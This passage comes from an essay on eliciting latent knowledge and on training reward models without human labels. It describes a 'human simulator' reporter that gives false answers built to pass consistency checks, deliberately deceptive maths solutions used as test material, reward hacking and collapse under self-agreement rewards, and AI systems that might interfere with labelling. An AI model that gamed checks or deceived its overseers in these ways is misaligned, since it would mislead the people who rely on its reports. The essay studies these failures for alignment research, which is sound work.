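A model could represent the truth clearly and still give labels that reflect only what people can observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. A burglar might steal the diamond and leave a fake picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, but a person watching the video sees nothing wrong.

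The developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They can only train it on scenes that people understand. At least two reporters would get all of these questions right:

| | Simple scene, where people can tell | Undetectable theft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents | Correct | "The diamond is gone" |
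| Human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video | Correct | "The diamond is there" |

Training can't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator by their answers, because the two agree wherever the developers have labels. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces them.

The same problem could arise in ICM even without human labels. As Farquhar and colleagues argued about CCS, a model needs to represent people's beliefs to predict their text, and labels based on what a well-informed person would say could be highly coherent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* similarly argues that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and might imitate human judgments instead of using their own better ones.

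Suppose truth and informed opinion agree on 95 of 100 claims. The labels for those 95 give no evidence for labelling by one rather than the other. If the model starts out favouring informed opinion nine to one, it will label the first of the other five claims to match that opinion, and that label becomes evidence for treating the remaining four the same way. The true labels for all five would fit together about as well, but the search is unlikely to reach them.

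Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a search for coherence will end in a coherent but false set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such theories contradict the training data and so score badly from the start, and that models with stronger reasoning will detect subtler contradictions. This is a good answer for conspiracy theories, which many people have rebutted in writing, but it is much weaker for a mistake that everyone shares, since the training text may contain nothing that contradicts it.

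The gender experiment is some evidence against the worry that the model merely imitates human judgments. A model that imitated the annotators would have been right about 60 per cent of the time, and the model tested did far better. But bloggers mention their husbands, wives and jobs constantly, while few people write down guesses about a stranger's gender. A model therefore has to learn about the bloggers themselves to predict their posts, and it has little human opinion to copy. TruthfulQA contains common misconceptions, but someone has corrected each of them in writing, and neither test includes an error that nobody has noticed.

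Stronger consistency checks might expose a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine two nearly identical scenes, with tampering that is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first would look suspicious. If developers compared enough scenes, answering honestly might become easier than keeping false answers consistent.

Consistency checks could fail if the reporter merely learns to "look consistent" on whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. They also argue that cheating could be easier than honest reporting, because the effort needed to satisfy people depends mostly on how people think, while the effort of translating the predictor's knowledge grows with the predictor. They call this argument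 far from conclusive and leave open the possibility that some check would favour the honest reporter.

The vault problem is mainly about a familiar concept that people can't check, since everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing. It also becomes a problem of representation when the predictor describes the world in other terms. Its internal model might record only what is at each point in space, with nothing that corresponds to "in the vault" or "in the burglar's bag". An honest reporter would then have to construct these concepts from what the predictor does represent. In the simple case that Christiano and colleagues describe, it would check each location against the list of places a person would name. They expect a real model to be much messier.

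### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Current experiments may make elicitation look easier than it will be. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that simple science questions like those in its tests almost certainly appear in some form in the training text of current models. A superhuman model might instead learn its most important abilities through reinforcement learning or by working out patterns for itself, so its training text would contain no examples of them. The researchers expect such latent abilities to be harder to elicit, and they conjecture that prompting would suffer more than fine-tuning, because prompting works best on tasks that are likely to appear in text. If so, ICM, which ordinarily finds its labels by prompting, would be affected.

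The accuracy guarantee from Qiu and colleagues also no longer holds here. The number of bits needed to describe the true labels can grow without limit when the examples have nothing in common with the training data or resemble only a vanishing fraction of it.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports a more encouraging result on images. In its experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled pictures for DINO, a newer model that had learned from pictures alone, without category labels. DINO ended up considerably more accurate than AlexNet. A model can evidently form useful categories that nobody showed it, and flawed labels can be enough to bring them out. But AlexNet's labels still indicated which categories people wanted, information that ICM doesn't have, and people already had words for those categories.

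### A small model and deceptive mathematics

The best evidence that coherence can reveal something beyond a model's own competence comes from an experiment by Qiu and colleagues. They gave GPT-5 problems from HARDMath, a benchmark of difficult applied mathematics, in groups of about five on related topics. They had it solve some groups honestly and told it to write "incorrect but convincing" solutions for others. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, then scored each group in two ways.

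One score was the sum of the log probabilities that the small model gave to the solutions separately. The other was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the solutions help to predict one another:

PMI = joint coherence of the group − Σ log₂ p(each solution alone)

For instance, suppose each of two solutions takes 100 bits to describe alone, but the second takes only 80 once the first is known. Their joint coherence is then −180, and their PMI is 20 bits. Two solutions with nothing in common would have a PMI of zero.

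The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it read them separately, but PMI gave the honest solutions higher scores. Qiu and colleagues explain that a deceptive argument has to leave out true statements that would expose it, so it can look plausible alone but fit poorly with other work on the same topic. A model may detect this mismatch even if it couldn't solve any of the problems.

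Qiu and colleagues describe the first score as direct judging, but it measures how predictable a text is, and a text can be predictable without being correct. The experiment doesn't show how the small model would have done if asked whether each solution was right. The deception was also artificial, and they say it is unclear whether the method would catch deception that arose naturally or had adapted to the test through training. Each group was entirely honest or entirely deceptive, but in practice one false solution might appear among several true ones.

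They also argue that making many related answers plausible together is equivalent to being truthful. The human simulator is a counterexample if it can pass the checks, because its answers are consistent across scenes but still false. A deceiver that knew all five problems in advance could also try to give consistent false answers.

The result is encouraging for concepts that a model represents weakly. A model far too small to judge the mathematics apparently had a weak signal about it, and comparing several solutions made that signal usable, which is the kind of gain mutual predictability is supposed to bring. But the result provides no evidence that coherence can find a new concept. Correct mathematics is a very familiar concept, and the researchers already knew which solutions were honest when they looked at the scores. Without that knowledge, they could have seen that some groups of solutions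 were more coherent than others, but they would have needed a separate reason to think that coherence indicated honesty.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract concepts from it that human players lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

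They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero's search picks one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the choice and that it lies along a direction v in the activations. Let z⁺ be the activations at one step of the chosen line and z⁻ those at the same step of a rejected line. They looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

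v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Keeping the sum small favours a direction that uses few components, and such a direction is more likely to represent a single idea. The inequality is reversed when the chosen line works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece.

To check the approach, the team applied a simpler version to known concepts. On new positions, the directions satisfied the required inequality 99 per cent of the time for concepts that describe which pieces are on the board, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes and 76 per cent for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish. As few as ten examples were often enough for the concepts about pieces.

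Most of the directions they found in AlphaZero were useless for teaching, so they filtered them twice. The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the test positions. They trained it on positions that exemplified the concept, then tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For those that passed, 50 rounds of training brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play.

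The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The team fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, although the positions were about equally varied. The team kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts passed both filters.

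Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried new positions. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the kingside, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues report that all four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its play. The study tested only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers describe many of the concepts as familiar chess ideas combined in ways that break the usual principles, so the players may have learned new uses for old concepts more than new concepts.

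Even so, the AlphaZero study is good evidence that a machine can represent useful distinctions that experts have missed, and that experts can learn some of them. But the study depended on supervision that ICM doesn't have. AlphaZero's search had already sorted lines of play into better and worse, and the rules of chess determine who wins, so a direction that helped explain the search's choices was likely to be about good play. For human values, researchers have no equivalent of a game result to help them decide which of a model's unfamiliar distinctions are worth learning.

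### Whether a name is enough

The grandmasters learned the concepts from chess positions, without being given names for them. Schut and colleagues accept that people may need new language to discuss such concepts, but they avoided needing it by relying on the players' ability to generalise. ICM, by contrast, specifies a concept to a language model mainly through the wording of the prompt.

Developers could add an invented word for the concept to the model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it, until prompts containing the word produce the right judgments on a set of examples. Gao and Gao's experiment with "foo" and "bar" suggests that this can work for a distinction the model already has. ICM could then label which of two responses is more "foo". If the concept is present but hard to describe, developers would not have to show the model the examples every time.

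The word's meaning would be only as precise as the examples made it. As with the labels from easier tasks, someone would still have to find examples that distinguish the intended concept from the alternatives, and know which answer is right. People can do this for a concept they understand but can't easily put into words, but they would first need to learn a concept they don't have, as the grandmasters did. A grandmaster who misunderstands AlphaZero's idea will choose a different move and can see the mistake, whereas a developer who misunderstands a new word for some quality in an assistant's answers could train on the wrong quality for a long time without noticing.

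## Building rewards from a model's own concepts

Developers who train an assistant on labels from ICM need more than accurate labels. Their case depends on five premises:

1. The pretrained model has the concept that they want to reward.
2. The task description and the inputs lead the model to that concept.
3. The labels that fit together best express it.
4. A reward model trained on those labels keeps to the concept while reinforcement learning pushes an assistant towards high scores.
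5. The concept is the right thing to reward.

If all five hold, training should move the assistant towards behaving as it should. The failures in earlier sections affect different premises:

| Premise | Examples of failure |
|---|---|
| The model has the concept | The training text barely expresses the concept, so the labels follow a clearer one |
| The description selects it | "Better poem" gives no hint of the sun, or a question about accuracy produces labels for political leaning |
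| The labels express it | The search calls every command sequence safe, or the labels follow what people would believe, as with the human simulator |
| The reward keeps to it | The assistant finds responses that the reward model overrates |
| It is the right target | The reward applies a majority's view to people who reject it, or confidently takes sides on an open political question |

The same labeling error can have different causes. For example, the wrong labels on politicians' statements could come from missing facts or from the pull of political leaning. If the target is wrong, better labels only make the assistant better at pursuing it.

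### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues trained a version of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant with a reward model that used no human labels. They built a set of 5,000 pairs of responses, and the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each pair by judging the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on those labels to make the reward model. For comparison, they trained another reward model on human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses in production.

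The team then used each reward model to train an assistant on a mix of mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks. Training ran for 250,000 episodes, and in each one the assistant attempted a task and received a score. The two assistants had about the same average score on prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The assistant trained with ICM's labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where the team suspects the human labels were especially good. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat prompts.

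The labels came from a variant of ICM, because production examples can be thousands of tokens (word pieces) long and too many of them won't fit in one prompt. The variant works as follows:

1. The model labels every pair without any worked examples.
2. Where labels contradict one another, the algorithm keeps the most confident one and changes the others to match.
3. It divides the data into parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other parts, and that copy relabels the part left out.
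4. It repairs contradictions again, merges the new labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process.

This procedure has no random starting labels, no temperature and no step that rejects a labelling for lowering the score U, so it resembles bootstrapping more than ICM's original search. It starts from a full set of zero-shot labels, which often trapped the original search in a poor labelling. Perhaps Claude 4 Sonnet's first guesses were good enough to avoid this. The result is therefore good evidence for training on a model's consistent labels, but weaker evidence for ICM's search.

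Wen and colleagues also measured how often their reward models picked the better of two responses on RewardBench:

| Average accuracy with ICM labels | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 512 pairs | 63% | 74% |
| 5,000 pairs | 69% | 79% |

With 5,000 pairs, ICM's labels did slightly better than human labels for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. So for Sonnet, the less accurate reward model produced an assistant that scored as well as the other one. One possible explanation is that a reward model's accuracy is an incomplete guide to its value in training, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes. That paper trains a model, without human labels, to score each step of a chain of reasoning. The scores were useful for reinforcement learning even though they didn't locate the faulty steps perfectly. The other possible explanation is how the team scored the assistants.

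### A reward model as the judge

Another reward model, a production model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants. "Higher on safety" therefore means that this model gave higher scores to the assistant's responses to safety prompts, not that people found them safer.

A separate judge can test whether a reward stays useful during training. Any reward model overrates some responses by accident. If the assistant had learned to produce those responses, it would have scored well with the reward model that trained it but probably worse with a different one. The assistant still did well with the judge after 250,000 episodes, or 50 for every labelled pair, which is fair evidence that the reward stayed useful over that amount of training.

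But the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the judge shares with the reward model. The pretrained versions of Opus and Sonnet come from the same developer and the same generation, so they may have similar biases, for instance towards cautious or neatly organised answers. That would favour the assistant trained on ICM's labels. But the Opus reward model may have learned partly from human labels like those used for the comparison, which would favour the other assistant. It is hard to tell which assistant the judge favoured without knowing the size of either bias. Training with a reward model that shares the judge's biases would also raise the judge's scores sooner, so the faster learning is ambiguous too.

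Researchers could easily check the assistants' mathematical answers against known solutions and test their code by running it. For chat and safety, people could compare responses without knowing which assistant wrote them.

### Too much coherence

Reinforcement learning and long searches apply optimization pressure that a short round of labelling does not. Qiu and colleagues found that when a model rewrote its answers over many rounds to make them consistent with each other, the responses sometimes became unnatural. They were still informative and scored well on automated benchmarks, but people would have found them odd.

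Qiu and colleagues explain this as over-optimisation. Suppose developers want readable answers, but what the pretrained model treats as coherent differs slightly from what they want. Qiu and colleagues argue that this difference affects accuracy only modestly, because their accuracy guarantee changes smoothly with it. But its effect on readability can be arbitrarily large, because the search keeps giving up readability for slightly more coherence. They also warn that too many unlabelled examples from a narrow topic can outweigh what the model previously learned about that topic, which can badly reduce accuracy.

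The proposed remedies are to stop early, use fewer examples or make the search less greedy. To find the right setting, developers have to watch for the point where accuracy or readability starts to fall, which requires a measure from outside the model.

Choosing when to stop early is also hard. In the experiment where a small model rewrote its own GSM8K answers, the best of 40 rounds came at about round 20 on average. But the reported standard error implies that the best round varied between runs by about 16 rounds, so many runs must have peaked near the beginning or the end. Stopping every run at round 20 would miss most of those peaks. The ten-point gap between the best and final rounds probably also exaggerates the decline. Even if accuracy had been steady, the highest of 40 measurements, each on 100 questions, could have been up to about ten points above the average by chance.

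In preliminary runs, the model's outputs occasionally collapsed into a narrow range when it generated new answers using only its latest ones as examples. Generating about half of the answers from the original prompt reduced the problem.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Other researchers use a model's agreement with itself as a reward. The model answers a problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1.

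In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write its own practice problems and solve them. Rewarding answers that matched the model's majority answer raised its accuracy from 79 to 95 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 per cent on linear equations. Rewarding only the format of the answers raised accuracy to 83 per cent on multiplication and 55 per cent on equations. Better formatting may therefore account for most of the gain on equations but much less of the gain on multiplication.

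He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this kind of training leads. Let p be the probability of the model's most common answer. If the model trained to completion on one round of votes, this would become

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. The odds of the most common answer go up by a factor of e^(1/β), whether or not it is correct. For example, suppose that a model gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30 per cent of the time, and that β is 1:

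| Completed rounds | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

In practice, each round of training moves the model only part of the way toward always giving its original majority answer. He et al. prove that the model still ends up there, provided that this answer stays the most common and keeps gaining probability.

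Their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed this pattern. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Rewards for confidence failed in other ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers, so the model became too brief. Two others averaged the model's confidence over the whole answer, and the model learned to repeat itself.

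The team also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems, and from right to wrong on one. In another test, they trained the model on six problems where the most highly rewarded answers were mostly wrong, and it still began to answer two other problems correctly. But those two had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. He and colleagues recommend such rewards mainly for small data sets, where they didn't see the same collapse.

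*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several Qwen and Llama models. With majority voting, only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics made lasting gains. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got better at science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A model that answers "0" to every problem always agrees with itself, so it gets full reward without solving anything. Rewards for certainty led to collapse in every setting. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

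### A reward that stays fixed

These collapses don't show what would happen to an assistant trained with ICM's labels. Majority voting recalculates the reward from the model's answers during training, so the model can raise its reward by agreeing with itself more. In the Claude experiment, the labels and the reward model were fixed before the assistant's training began.

Rahman and colleagues also tested fixed errors, which are closer to ICM's situation. They replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers and left them in place throughout training. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with up to 70 per cent of the answers wrong. Llama models got worse on the same subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems. So a fixed reward can be useful despite many errors, but the model needs to be good at the subject.

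The effect of a reward's errors also depends on whether they have a common component across a batch of examples, which *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* examines. ICM's errors are likely to have one, as with its labels on political claims, so they would add up in training instead of cancelling out.

Training the model on the subject first can help. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. The resulting model improved with majority voting, which hadn't helped the standard assistant version. Training on the mathematical text alone wasn't enough. However, the team had kept only reasoning that reached the correct final answer, so the method still used correct answers, but at an earlier stage.

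He and colleagues put more hope in checks outside the model, such as compilers for code and programs that verify mathematical proofs. These remain reliable however capable the model becomes. But no such check exists for much of what an assistant does.

### Where people come in

Wen and colleagues propose that people write the principles and check how the model interprets them, so that people decide the target and the model does most of the work of applying it. For the checking, they suggest scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work they would struggle to judge alone, for instance by criticising it.

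A principle like "be helpful and harmless" doesn't settle many cases, especially when two principles conflict. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub and colleagues therefore add concrete examples of how a principle applies to a particular group. They propose collecting human labels where the model is least certain, as in their four-label repair, though this can miss mistakes the model is confident about, such as stereotypes.

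Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. Their example is using unsupervised labels to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. Developers would have no correct labels for such cases, so a faulty detector could appear to work until harm had occurred. They recommend testing methods on data sets that contain the problems expected in actual use, but warn that a method could pass and still fail because of a problem nobody anticipated. Their own tests didn't cover AI systems that deliberately interfere with the labelling.

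These proposals are compatible, and the disagreement is about how much checking is enough. Suppose a reward model makes a serious mistake on one response in 200. If people check 100 responses at random, they have a 61 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they need to check about 600, or 1,200 if they recognise only half the mistakes they see. If they can't recognise the mistakes, more checks won't help. Wen and colleagues' plan is therefore most convincing where people can judge a response with help, and Canavan and colleagues' warning matters most where they can't even then.

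### A reward for a medical-advice assistant

One reward can need labels from several sources. Maria, an imaginary patient, is 78 and has an irregular heartbeat that raises her risk of a stroke. She asks an assistant whether to take a blood thinner, which would lower that risk but make serious bleeding more likely. A good answer has to get the facts right and take account of what matters to her. The developers also have to decide how hard the assistant should press her if she declines. The model may also have found a pattern in recordings of her heartbeat that predicts strokes better than her doctors can.

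| Part of the reward | Source of labels | Test that could expose a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about strokes and bleeding | Clinical trials, current guidelines and specialists, with ICM extending their answers to new wordings | Questions on which older and newer guidelines disagree |
| Maria's priorities | Maria herself | Two patients with the same medical record and opposite priorities |
| How hard to press her | A public policy set by an accountable body | Pairs of responses that the policy treats as equally acceptable |
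| The pattern in her heartbeat | What later happened to patients | Patients whose doctors turned out to be wrong |

ICM is best suited to the facts, because medical text discusses them at length and developers can write useful consistency rules. For example, "4 in 100 people like you have a stroke each year" and "96 in 100 don't" must get the same label. The most likely failure is that ICM labels an outdated belief as true. Doctors used to give many patients like Maria aspirin to prevent strokes, and older texts recommend it. Current guidelines generally advise against using it in place of a blood thinner, but labels based on the older view could still be very consistent with each other. Developers can test for this because specialists know which advice has changed.

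Maria's priorities have to come from her. She might dread being disabled by a stroke, or she might care more about avoiding another daily medicine and the worry of bleeding. The developers would learn more by asking how many serious bleeds she would risk to prevent one stroke than by asking whether she values her health. If the reward model ranks the same responses highest for her and for a patient with the opposite priorities, it is scoring answers for an average patient.

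Even a person's own words may not be enough to convey what they value to an AI system. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, such as a friend's happiness, which they can't observe directly. An AI system may picture the world differently and have nothing that corresponds to those things. Having the system aim for the person to believe their friend is happy wouldn't solve the problem, because people want their friends to actually be happy.

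Suppose Maria says she doesn't want "thin blood". She thinks the drug makes blood watery, but it slows clotting. Nothing the drug does matches her concept, so the developers can't reward the assistant for avoiding thin blood. Replacing it with "risk of bleeding" would be a guess, since she may be worried about feeling weak or losing her independence. The assistant has to explain what the drug does and ask again, and her new answer is a better label than her first one.

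People disagree about how hard to press her. Some think a good adviser should try to change the mind of somebody who is refusing useful treatment, while others would explain the risks once and leave the decision to her. ICM would probably settle on one view and apply it consistently. A health service could instead publish a policy that allows both approaches within limits, and people who disagree could challenge it. The reward model should then give the two approaches about the same score on average. If it scores one much higher, the labels contain a moral choice that isn't in the policy.

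Doctors' opinions are the wrong labels for the pattern in her heartbeat, because a reward model trained on them would learn to match the doctors. Later strokes are better labels, but they take years to occur. They can also mislead, because if doctors treat everyone the model flags, some strokes never happen and correct predictions look like false alarms. Developers could instead use old recordings from patients whose outcomes are known, and test the model on hospitals left out of training. The most informative cases are patients whom doctors misjudged, since a model that only imitates doctors will misjudge them too. Such a test could show that the model predicts strokes well, but a clinical trial would be needed to show that acting on its predictions helps patients.

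Adding up the scores from the four parts could teach the assistant to reassure people at the expense of accuracy, which is another risk. An accurate answer might get 0.9 for facts and 0.5 for fitting Maria's priorities, while a more reassuring answer with a factual error gets 0.6 and 0.9. Reinforcement learning would then favor the second answer, because its total is 1.5 rather than 1.4. Developers could reject answers with serious factual errors before comparing the rest. Keeping the scores separate would also make it easier to find out which source of labels had failed.

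### Putting a model's activity into words

Some tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, which could help developers find failures that the scores don't reveal. In an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) reports good progress on such tools and writes that Anthropic already uses them to monitor its models. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

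These descriptions could still suggest what to test. Suppose developers apply such a tool to the reward model while it scores advice for Maria, and the description mentions "sounds like an experienced doctor". They could then write two answers with the same facts, one in a confident professional tone and one in plain language, and compare the scores. If the confident version consistently scores higher, they have found a fault, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the description being right.

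A description with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence, because the tool may have left something out. The risk is greatest for the pattern in Maria's heartbeat, which may have no name. A tool limited to ordinary words might describe it as the nearest familiar condition, such as an enlarged heart. Her doctors would recognise the term and might approve the prediction, even though the model based it on something else.
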